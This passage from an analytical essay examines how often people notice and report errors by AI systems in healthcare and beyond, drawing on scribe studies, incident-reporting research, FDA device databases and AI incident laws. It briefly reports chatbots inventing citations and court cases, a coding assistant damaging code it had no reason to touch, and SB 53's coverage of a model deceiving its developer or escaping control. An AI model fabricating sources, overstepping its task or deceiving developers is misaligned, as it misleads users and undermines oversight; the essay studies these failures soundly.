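The nearest equivalent for AI scribes is Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin's (2026) *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, which covers 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network between May 2024 and November 2025. The physicians got access to Abridge's scribe at different times, and the software recorded the share of its text they left unedited. That share should rise if physicians gradually stopped reading drafts closely.

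In the raw data, the share of the scribe's text that physicians left unchanged hardly changed over time, staying at roughly 80% to 90%. But when Aslim and colleagues compared physicians with themselves over time, they estimated that this share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in the first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to 12 months. They describe this as deepening reliance.

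The larger estimates are hard to believe. For primary-care physicians, the reported rise by six to 12 months is 30.5 points. These physicians accepted about 80% to 85% of the text as soon as they got the scribe, so that rise would take them well past 100%. The calculation may include months before a physician had the scribe, with acceptance set to zero. It uses 27,639 observations, the same number as another calculation in the paper, in which access to the scribe raises acceptance by 81 points. A jump that large makes sense only if the earlier months count as zero. If they also count as zero in the first calculation, some of the apparent growth in acceptance comes from physicians starting to use the scribe, and the flat raw average is more reliable.

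Even a real rise could have several explanations. Physicians recorded about three more minutes of audio per note after six to 12 months, and Aslim and colleagues suggest that they may have learned to give the scribe better material. The software may also have improved. A doctor who reads a draft closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who signs it unread. Because the study did not measure errors in the notes, it can't separate these explanations from careless signing.

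Abridge's software could provide a better measure. It lets a physician highlight any passage in a note and see the matching part of the transcript. If the company logged how often each physician did this, a hospital could see whether this kind of checking declined over time. The logs would not capture checks that physicians make by comparing the note with their memory of the conversation.

Physicians could also rate notes from one to five stars. They became slightly more likely to do so with experience, by 2.8 points after two to five months and 3.6 points after six to 12. In primary care, however, the increase shrank from 11.7 points to 7.3 between those two periods, even though these physicians were using the scribe for more notes. The doubt about the starting point applies here too, but the figures don't suggest that physicians across the network stopped giving explicit feedback within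 a year.

Other studies of scribes often don't measure change over time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot in Hawaii in which clinicians assessed 494 of their own AI-drafted notes. The clinicians said that 83.6% of the notes needed edits to less than a quarter of the text and that 21.1% needed none. These figures don't show whether the clinicians edited less in the third month than in the first. They also depend on the clinicians' own ability to spot mistakes.

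Few studies track the same users' edits, overrides or complaints for months, and longer studies often measure something else. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, reports a shift towards relying on AI for complex technical tasks. Both results support the idea that trust can grow with use, but neither shows how many errors people caught.

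### Losing the ability to notice

Users may also miss errors because they are out of practice. Reminders to check carefully might help a complacent doctor, who could find the mistake by looking, but would do little for one who has lost the skill to recognise it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then did some examinations with the AI and others without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

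Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with a heavier workload may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. We can't rule this out because nobody knows how many the doctors missed in either period.

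The results with AI make these objections more serious. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. If the AI helped them at all, something else must have lowered detection. Lost skill could explain this, but so could busier doctors or healthier patients. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight on the screen, a habit they might be able to drop quickly.

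The study is therefore a reason to test for lost skill, but it doesn't prove that AI causes it. It also measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not how often they caught growths the AI had missed. The two abilities are probably related, because a doctor has to recognise an adenoma unaided to notice that the software failed to mark it. A hospital could check for a decline by having doctors do some examinations without AI every month and comparing the results over a year or more, adjusting for workload and patient mix.

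Writing may need similar practice. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, doesn't use the assessment and treatment plan that an AI scribe drafts. She explains in workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) that she thinks a case through by writing this part herself. A doctor who has worked out her own plan also has something to compare with the draft when the scribe gets a drug wrong.

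## Surveys and interviews: why people do not report errors they notice

Dai and colleagues studied an AI scribe at an American hospital system, where 415 of the 470 physicians who used it sent no written comments through the app in 16 months. The other 55 commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations (less than 1%), and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. The topics also depended on who chose to write, since a group of complaints about sleep medicine seems to reflect one specialist who commented often. Researchers can't learn from a log why the other physicians stayed silent, so they have to ask them.

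### Why chatbot users give up on feedback

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven came from technology companies and universities and used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly wanted things like factual answers or clothing recommendations. The researchers compared the interviews with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as the situation demands. They identified four barriers to good feedback:

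- **Common ground:** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user stops trying to steer it back. One participant found it "honestly easier to restart" or to write the code without help.
- **Verifiability:** The user can't cheaply check whether an answer is true or whether the chatbot has taken a correction into account. One participant said that a chatbot made up one or two of every five research papers it cited. Another didn't check every line and relied on "more of a gut check".
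- **Communication:** The user can see that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask questions that would help. One participant struggled to describe where the parts of a chart should go.
- **Informativeness:** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user's reply contains too little detail to fix it. One participant's coding assistant damaged parts of a program it had no reason to touch. Several participants tended to send the same request again, one of them "out of sheer laziness".

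Verifiability is partly a detection problem, because someone who relies on a gut check may never notice the error. The other three barriers affect people who already know that something is wrong. These people can also stop giving feedback when the chatbot performs worst. One participant stopped once a chatbot had got basic things wrong more than twice. Another said that if a task had needed seven prompts, they probably wouldn't try it again.

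Four of the five less experienced users said or agreed that they hadn't known they could give feedback. This barrier is simpler than the others, and a developer could address it by asking for feedback.

The study is small, and a single researcher coded the interviews. It mainly covers corrections made during a conversation, where the user hopes to get a better answer straight away. A complaint to the company offers no such reward, so people who don't correct a chatbot for their own benefit seem unlikely to report its mistakes for the benefit of others. But the barriers aren't fixed, since people gave more and better feedback when the team tested an interface designed to lower them.

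### What GPs find and fix in AI notes

General practitioners (GPs) who use AI scribes have a stronger reason to correct errors because they are responsible for the patient's record. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in the United Kingdom in August 2025. Of these, 141 used an AI scribe, and 86% of those users had Heidi Health.

Of the users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Nearly all notes were corrected by 41% of users, and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half (52%) considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Users most often saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex medical history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%).

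Even so, 80% said the scribe reduced the time they spent on documentation. Blease and colleagues suggest that GPs treat its output as a draft, which they can edit faster than they could write a note from scratch. The respondents were volunteers from an online network for doctors, so they may be keener on technology than most GPs.

The questionnaire covered errors, corrections, workload and patient consent, but its listed topics don't include reporting errors to anyone. If physicians in the American hospital system noticed errors in 10% of their notes, the low end of the range that many GPs gave, they would have seen about 5,000 faulty notes. They commented on at most 467 of them, or 9%. The two groups worked in different countries and mostly used different products, so this rough comparison only illustrates the possible gap between noticing errors and reporting them.

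### Whom doctors tell

Other surveys of AI errors in health care also provide little information about what people did after noticing one. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year. Of these, 31% had and 35% were unsure, which is worrying because their jobs include knowing about errors. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (2026) surveyed 109 hospital, clinic and academic staff in Romania and found that 39% had witnessed an AI error or near miss. Nurses had the lowest average score for readiness to report one, but the score doesn't measure whether they had actually filed a report.

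Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, did ask doctors whom they had told, although about electronic medical records in general and not AI. In their survey of Swiss physicians, 398 said that their record software had been involved in an incident in the previous four weeks that put patient safety at risk. They could name more than one person or channel:

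| Whom the physician told | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Colleagues | 41.0% |
| A supervisor | 34.7% |
| The critical incident reporting system | 32.2% |
| The IT department or the software's vendor | 25.6% |
| Nobody | 17.6% |

About half of the physicians (49.7%) used neither of the formal channels, and only a quarter went directly to the people who could change the software. These physicians had already noticed the problem, linked it to the software and decided that it was dangerous. People would probably report a seemingly trivial slip in an AI draft less often. Only about one in ten of the invited physicians completed the survey, and those who cared enough to complete it may also report faults in record software more often than others. Schwappach and colleagues add that some vendors' contracts restrict clinicians from sharing screenshots and other information about safety problems.

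*Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* also found that most staff reported errors informally. Of 247 staff who had encountered a medical error of any kind in the past two years, 86% had reported it informally, such as by telling someone, but only 56% had used the official form. Among nurses, 73% had used the form, compared with 24% of doctors. If doctors elsewhere are as reluctant, many errors made by AI scribes may never be formally reported, since doctors are usually the ones who check the drafts.

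### Time, fear and silence

Researchers have studied for decades why hospital staff don't report incidents. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies published up to 2014 and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of the consequences, including blame and lawsuits, came up 161 times. Heavy workloads came up 50 times and the time it takes to file a report 29 times. These counts partly reflect what researchers chose to ask about.

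Surveys differ on how much fear discourages reporting. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of cancer-care staff worried about legal action and 48% about unfair blame. But in the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, only 6% of trainee doctors thought they would be punished, while 45% cited the time a report takes. Workplace culture may explain some of the difference. People may also find it easier to say they are too busy than to say they are afraid.

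Fear probably matters less when a doctor catches the mistake in an AI draft, because the doctor has done nothing wrong. It matters more once the doctor has signed the note. In the United Kingdom, clinicians remain legally responsible for the record, so a GP who reports a wrong dose in a signed note is also reporting their own failure to catch it.

Lack of time is a more obvious obstacle. Nearly half of the scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey saw 26 to 30 patients a day. A GP who used the scribe for 26 patients a day and found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes would have about three to eight faulty notes. If each report took five minutes, the GP would spend 15 to 40 minutes a day reporting errors that may have taken seconds to fix.

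Staff are also less willing to spend that time if nothing seems to come of it. A midwife in *Beyond the report* (2026), a study of maternity services, had filed many reports with recommendations and couldn't recall getting a response. A junior doctor in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (2026), a study of South African hospitals, saw little motivation to fill in forms without knowing whether they did any good. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that 39% of respondents to the 2025 NHS staff survey in England did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made in response to reported errors.

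Filing a report may deepen these doubts. Among the Japanese trainees, 12.6% of those who had filed a report complained of getting no feedback, compared with 7.4% of those who had not. Those who had filed one were also more likely to say that reporting would bring no improvement (8.3% compared with 5.2%). The differences are small, and the survey did not follow the same people over time, but the results suggest that an organisation can lose its most willing reporters by not replying. ECRI, which has begun collecting reports of AI errors in health care, promises to investigate each one and tell the sender what it finds.

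### Errors fixed on the spot

People may not think an error is worth reporting once someone has fixed it. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a Canadian teaching hospital about safety problems they could solve themselves. Most usually fixed the problem without reporting it. For example, nurses who found dry alcohol swabs kept opening packets until they found a wet one, and it took some time before anyone asked why so many were dry.

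Staff treated more dangerous mistakes the same way. One nurse said that if she reported every wrong bag of intravenous fluid that someone picked up and put back, "we would drown in paperwork". In another case, a patient received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting insulin. The team noticed early and checked the patient's blood sugar, and a trainee doctor concluded that the mistake did not need a report. One nurse said she should report a prescription for a hundred times the right dose even if someone corrected it in time, but few of her colleagues agreed.

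Other studies found similar attitudes. Only 22% of staff in the Kenyan survey said they would consistently document an error caught before it reached the patient. In a Jordanian study cited in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (2025), about half of the nurses thought a medication error had to be serious to be worth reporting. Doctors may have an even higher threshold. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of research on medical devices, cites a survey in which nurses were three times as likely as doctors to report events that caused no harm.

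This is probably the most important barrier for AI drafts, because correcting them is part of the job. A nurse who stops the wrong infusion knows that something went wrong, but a doctor who changes 80 units of insulin to 8 in a draft is using the AI scribe as intended, and the finished note contains no trace of the mistake. A shorter form or a promise of anonymity would not help much, since people consider the effort and risk of reporting only if they think there is something to report.

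Hewitt and Chreim also found that staff saw a mistake affecting a single patient as a one-off and recurring problems as a normal part of hospital life, which gave them reasons to report neither. Suppose an AI scribe confuses the same two drugs once for each of 200 doctors. If every doctor fixes the mistake as a one-off, the developer receives no reports of an error that has happened 200 times. If each doctor saw the mistake every day, they might get so used to correcting it that they still wouldn't report it.

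The doctors' restraint is reasonable up to a point. Archer and colleagues warn that too many reports can make it impossible to investigate each one properly, and a hospital would gain little from a report of every misspelled name. The scribe's software may record the corrections anyway, but someone would have to find the corrected doses among many more changes in wording.

### Errors that people cannot count

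Surveys can only ask people about the errors they noticed. Suppose two GPs use the same AI scribe, and 30% of its drafts contain an error. One GP reads closely, catches nine in ten of the faulty drafts, and tells a survey that 27% of notes have errors. The other skims, catches a third of them, and reports 10%. Both answer honestly, but the second GP seems to have much better software. If the first GP began to skim too, the scribe would appear to improve in yearly surveys even if its error rate stayed the same.

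Doctors probably miss many errors, as they did in Biro and colleagues' test with AI-drafted replies. The seriousness ratings have the same weakness, because the GPs could rate only the errors they recognised.

Doctors rely less on memory when asked to assess individual notes, but they can still overlook errors, and the assessments take effort. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes during a two-month pilot and assessed 356 of them, or 4.7%.

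Blease and colleagues compare their results with an American survey in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious. They suggest that AI scribes may produce fewer or less serious errors than existing ways of writing notes, though they call for direct tests. The comparison is weak because the patients found mistakes in their records after clinicians had had a chance to correct them, while the GPs described mistakes they had caught themselves. A fair comparison would need patients or independent reviewers to look for errors in AI-drafted notes that GPs had already checked.

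## Incident databases: how much harm reporting systems capture

To estimate what share of failures an incident database captures, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone reporting them. In medicine, reviewers can read the records of a random sample of patients, list every case in which care caused harm, and check how many of those cases also appear in the reporting system.

The second count is seldom complete. Suppose reviewers find 300 harmful events, of which 42 have reports, for a capture rate of 14%. If another 100 events were neither recorded nor reported, the true rate is 42 out of 400, or 10.5%. A harm that staff never wrote down is unlikely to have an incident report either, so capture rates based on record reviews are probably somewhat too high.

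### What hospitals miss

The Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has made this comparison twice. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Screeners looked for warning signs, such as a return to hospital within 30 days, and passed 420 cases to physicians, who identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

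Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than less serious harm, and they had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. The kind of event mattered more, since staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a single moment. An infection develops over days and looks like an ordinary complication.

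HHS OIG also asked administrators why staff had not reported the other events. The administrators thought that staff would not have seen 62% of all events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of kinds that staff usually report. Together with the reported events, these make up the 38% of events (after rounding) that staff would have recognised as reportable. Staff reported a little over a third of those. Even if they had reported all of them, the capture rate would have been only 38%.

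These reasons are partly guesswork, since administrators were explaining about two years later why their colleagues hadn't reported the harm. The hospitals may also have lost some reports or been reluctant to hand them over, in which case the true capture rate was higher than 14%. And the study counted harm whether or not anyone had made an error, so it is only a rough guide to AI errors. Someone corrects many of those errors before they hurt anybody, and staff have even less reason to report them.

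The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), examined harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of these were missing from the hospitals' systems and that HHS OIG could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. The hospitals had definitely captured 94 events, or 35%.

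HHS OIG sees signs of improvement in the fall in the share of harm events that hospitals missed, from 86% to 49%. The capture rate rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%, depending on how unclear cases are counted. But the later study covered "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", a broader category than the first study used. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). Both methods can find harm without a filed report, so hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without any increase in staff reporting.

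According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not separate another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Harm would be similarly hard to recognise if an AI system overlooked a tumour. Patients with cancer often get worse, so the patient's decline would give nobody an obvious reason to go back to the scan.

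### How many side effects lie behind a report

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades, so researchers have had many chances to measure how many go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with a more intensive search for side effects. In the median study, the reporting system had missed 94% of the side effects.

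It would be convenient to multiply the number of reports by a fixed factor to get the true number of side effects. But the studies differ too much for that. In the middle half of them, the share that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%:

| Share of side effects reported | Side effects behind 100 reports |
|---|---|
| 18% | about 560 |
| 6% | about 1,670 |
| 2% | 5,000 |

The same 100 reports could therefore represent anywhere from 560 to about 5,000 side effects, and half of the studies fall outside this range. An AI developer could not reliably use the 6% figure to estimate the number of errors from the number of complaints.

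In some settings, serious side effects were more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious side effects. When researchers looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%. Doctors may report such a reaction more often because they know what to look for, but they still miss or leave out most cases.

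British data show how uneven the coverage can be. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared hospital statistics from 1996 to 2000 with side-effect reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. For 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number in the hospital statistics. A ratio above 100% means the hospital statistics also missed cases, so treating them as complete would overestimate the share of cases that the Yellow Cards captured.

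### Do reports fade after launch?

If people report less as they get used to a product, reports should fall some time after its launch. In drug safety research, the Weber effect is the claim that reports of a new drug's side effects rise for about two years after approval and then drop. J. C. P. Weber described it in 1984 for a group of anti-inflammatory drugs in the United Kingdom.

Weber's claim was narrower than the popular version of it. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, point out that Weber attributed the decline to mild or trivial reactions and found that doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to pay special attention to side effects in a drug's first two years. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because this period ended.

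Hoffman and colleagues looked for the pattern in 334,984 American reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for the first three quarters after approval and then stayed roughly level. The researchers could follow reports on 42 of the drugs from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth. Twenty of these drugs showed a statistically significant trend, which was downward for only six.

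This is good evidence against a general rule that the number of reports collapses after two years. It is weaker evidence that people stay equally willing to report, because the researchers did not know how many patients took each drug. If a drug draws 1,000 reports a quarter while its users grow from 100,000 to 200,000, reports per user have halved. Hoffman and colleagues cite another study that adjusted for usage and also found no Weber effect. Their own sample included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which leaves out any drug that people largely stopped reporting on early. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company with a commercial interest in such data.

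Later research has found the Weber pattern for some drugs but not others. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on one of them, nusinersen, peaked at the end of the second year and then fell, but reports on the other two did not. The study lists several possible reasons for nusinersen's decline, including patients switching to another drug, so even a close match to the Weber pattern doesn't necessarily mean that doctors lost interest.

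Researchers also sometimes apply the term "Weber effect" too broadly. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect pattern" in reports that peaked in 2019. Doctors had already used the drug for decades by then, so the peak can't be a reaction to its launch.

The drug studies don't give AI developers a standard curve for complaints after a release, but Weber's distinction between mild and serious reactions may help them interpret a fall in complaints. If trivial complaints fall while serious ones keep arriving at the same rate per user, people may have stopped reporting small faults.

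### AI devices in the American database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices the FDA had cleared for sale to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023.

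Nearly two thirds of these reports concern two products, a machine that identifies microbes in patient samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues state that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure looks too high, since their own breakdown by type of product gives the four most-reported types 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%.

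A second study shows more clearly how many devices have no reports. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE in November 2024 for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found adverse event reports for 36 devices (5.2%) and none for the other 655. The 36 devices had 489 reports in total, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found. The two teams used different lists of devices and matched reports to them separately, so the count depends on the method used.

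The reports are often too incomplete to explain what went wrong. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event and 32% lacked its date. They state that 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, although the counts they list come to 65%. For medical devices in general, the share was 43%. These omissions matter because a nurse and a patient at home can judge different things about a device, and AI may perform differently depending on where people use it and on whom. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get the missing details. The glucose monitor's maker recorded that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff and that another never answered its messages.

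Many reports also have little to do with the AI. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths. In both, a relative had told the glucose monitor's maker that a user had died. One relative later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other report suggested that the device was involved. In another case, a heart analysis missed a problem, the patient later had serious chest pain, and the manufacturer reported an injury. After investigating, the manufacturer attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. A researcher who didn't read each account would count all three as harm done by AI devices.

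Researchers have less data from other countries. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, planned a review of such reports and found only three countries with usable public sources: the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. The Australian database had no search term for AI, so the researchers had to search for "software" and sort the results by hand. The British source was a collection of manufacturers' notices describing how they had corrected safety problems, so a fault that nobody corrected would not appear there.

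### Wrong predictions that are not malfunctions

About 91% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' sample describe malfunctions. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The rule suits a pump that stops or a cable that overheats better than it suits AI, because an AI system can give a wrong answer while working exactly as its maker designed it.

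Babic and colleagues use the example of software that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. The patient turns out to be healthy. This does not show that the software failed, because even if its estimates are accurate, about one in five such patients will be healthy. Suppose it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. About 80 should have had it, so the software is badly miscalibrated. But a doctor who saw only one of the 70 healthy patients would have no grounds for a report, because a healthy result for one patient is consistent with an accurate estimate.

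Lower accuracy in one group of patients is hidden in the same way. A program might detect 95% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. If 900 of every 1,000 cancers occur in the first group, the program finds 855 there and 80 in the second, for a respectable-looking 93.5% overall. To a doctor, a missed cancer in the second group looks like any miss in the first. Someone can find the gap only by comparing the program's results with the true diagnoses of many patients in both groups.

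Users can't detect and report these failures in the usual way. Even a user who checks every output perfectly can't see a pattern spread across thousands of other people's cases, so an organisation can't fix the problem by making its staff more vigilant or its forms shorter. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in how customers use a device, and check whether it treats similar patients alike. They also suggest labels that describe the patients on whom the manufacturers trained and tested the device.

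Software that is merely useless can also go unreported. In another of their examples, emergency doctors start to ignore a program that ranks patients by urgency because they find it unhelpful. The doctors have no injury or breakdown to report, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA learns that the product has failed.

### Reading an empty record

Nearly 95% of the devices in Lin and colleagues' study had no reported adverse events. Many of them may be safe. Most AI devices help read medical images, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software can overrule it before anyone is harmed. Some devices may also have had few users. MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so ten reports could come from a thousand uses or from ten million.

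The record may also be empty because nobody can see the failures. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, mostly because of software problems such as wrong doses or lost scans. Of these, 26 had no adverse event on file. Those 26 are not all reporting failures, since a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests before it hurts anyone. But they show that a device with no adverse event reports can still have a fault worth recalling.

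Babic and colleagues warn against treating the two most-reported products as the worst, because their makers may take the duty to report more seriously. Many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports are about mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip. A company that reports each of these mistakes will look worse than one that dismisses them. A remote monitoring system for heart patients had only two reports, but both were about its failure to send an emergency alert to the right people. No patient suffered severe harm, but another such failure could kill someone.

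Devices that reached the market recently are especially hard to judge. In Lin and colleagues' study, 2.0% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had a reported adverse event, compared with 7.1% of older ones. Newer devices may be safer, but there has also been less time for problems to occur and be noticed. A hospital that chose the device with the fewest reported events might therefore only be choosing the newest one.

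The capture rates for hospitals and drugs do not establish that the true number of AI failures is seven or 17 times the number of reports. Neither study of AI devices had an independent count of failures, and the older figures concern harm that reviewers could find in a patient's notes. An AI error is often harder to trace, since the notes may not mention that a program was involved. I expect a lower capture rate for AI, but nobody can derive a number from these databases.

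### Collections built from the news

Most AI products are not medical devices and have no official database of this kind. Several organisations have tried to fill the gap with public collections. Anyone can suggest an entry for the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Editors review each suggestion and group published reports, mostly news articles, by event. The OECD's monitor, which has the entry on Abridge's note-taking software, automatically gathers news from around the world and uses AI models to identify and classify incidents.

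AI incident databases include reports that no device regulator would accept, such as those of fraud with cloned voices or dangerous advice from a chatbot. Developers can use them to learn what has already gone wrong elsewhere, since one credible report is enough to show that a failure can happen.

But a failure makes the news only if someone notices it, connects it with AI, and tells a journalist or posts about it in public, and an editor finds it interesting. The London man's false diabetes diagnosis met all these conditions, but a doctor who corrects a wrong dose in a draft has nothing newsworthy to report. Companies also settle some complaints privately, and a fault in an internal tool may never become known outside the firm.

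Journalists are more likely to cover harm that is sudden, unusual and easy to explain. A hiring program that ranks one group of applicants slightly too low may harm thousands of people, but none of them experiences an event that a reporter could describe. In 2023, news outlets around the world covered a brief that New York lawyers had filed with court cases ChatGPT had invented, but a journalist has much less reason to write about the five-hundredth such brief. Coverage of a common failure could therefore fade even if the failure stays just as frequent, much as Weber thought doctors stopped reporting mild side effects.

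The number of recorded incidents can also rise when AI systems behave no worse, for example if newspapers hire more technology reporters or a monitor adds more news sources. Neither collection can show how often people used the systems. A chart of incidents per year therefore mainly reflects public attention to AI failures and is a poor basis for judging whether the technology is getting safer.

### When the law requires a report

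Legal requirements to report incidents should reduce the dependence on volunteers and journalists. Two of the most prominent are in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train |
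| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, and certain deception of the developer by a model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering the incident |
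| Shorter deadlines | Ten days for a death, two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That would in practice postpone reporting too, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems.

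Both laws set a high threshold for reporting. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Under the AI Act, the incident must have led to harm or a breach of rights. Neither law requires a report if a pharmacist stops a wrong insulin order in time, whereas the British rules for medical devices do. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because European device law has its own reporting rules.

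Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when someone becomes aware of the incident. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider at once. The provider must then report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. If the user never recognises the harm, or blames it on human error, the provider may never learn of an incident to report. A provider whose customers check less each year could therefore report fewer and fewer of its system's failures and still comply with the law.

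American hospitals fail to report many harmful events even when reporting is mandatory. Of the 293 harmful events in HHS OIG's first study, 35 met the criteria for mandatory reporting to a state, but hospitals reported only three. In most cases the hospital had not identified the event, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The memo also examines the 94 events that hospitals captured in the second study. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them to a state or to a federal infection-tracking system, but reported five. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an event did not meet the criteria, and others could not establish whether they had reported it.

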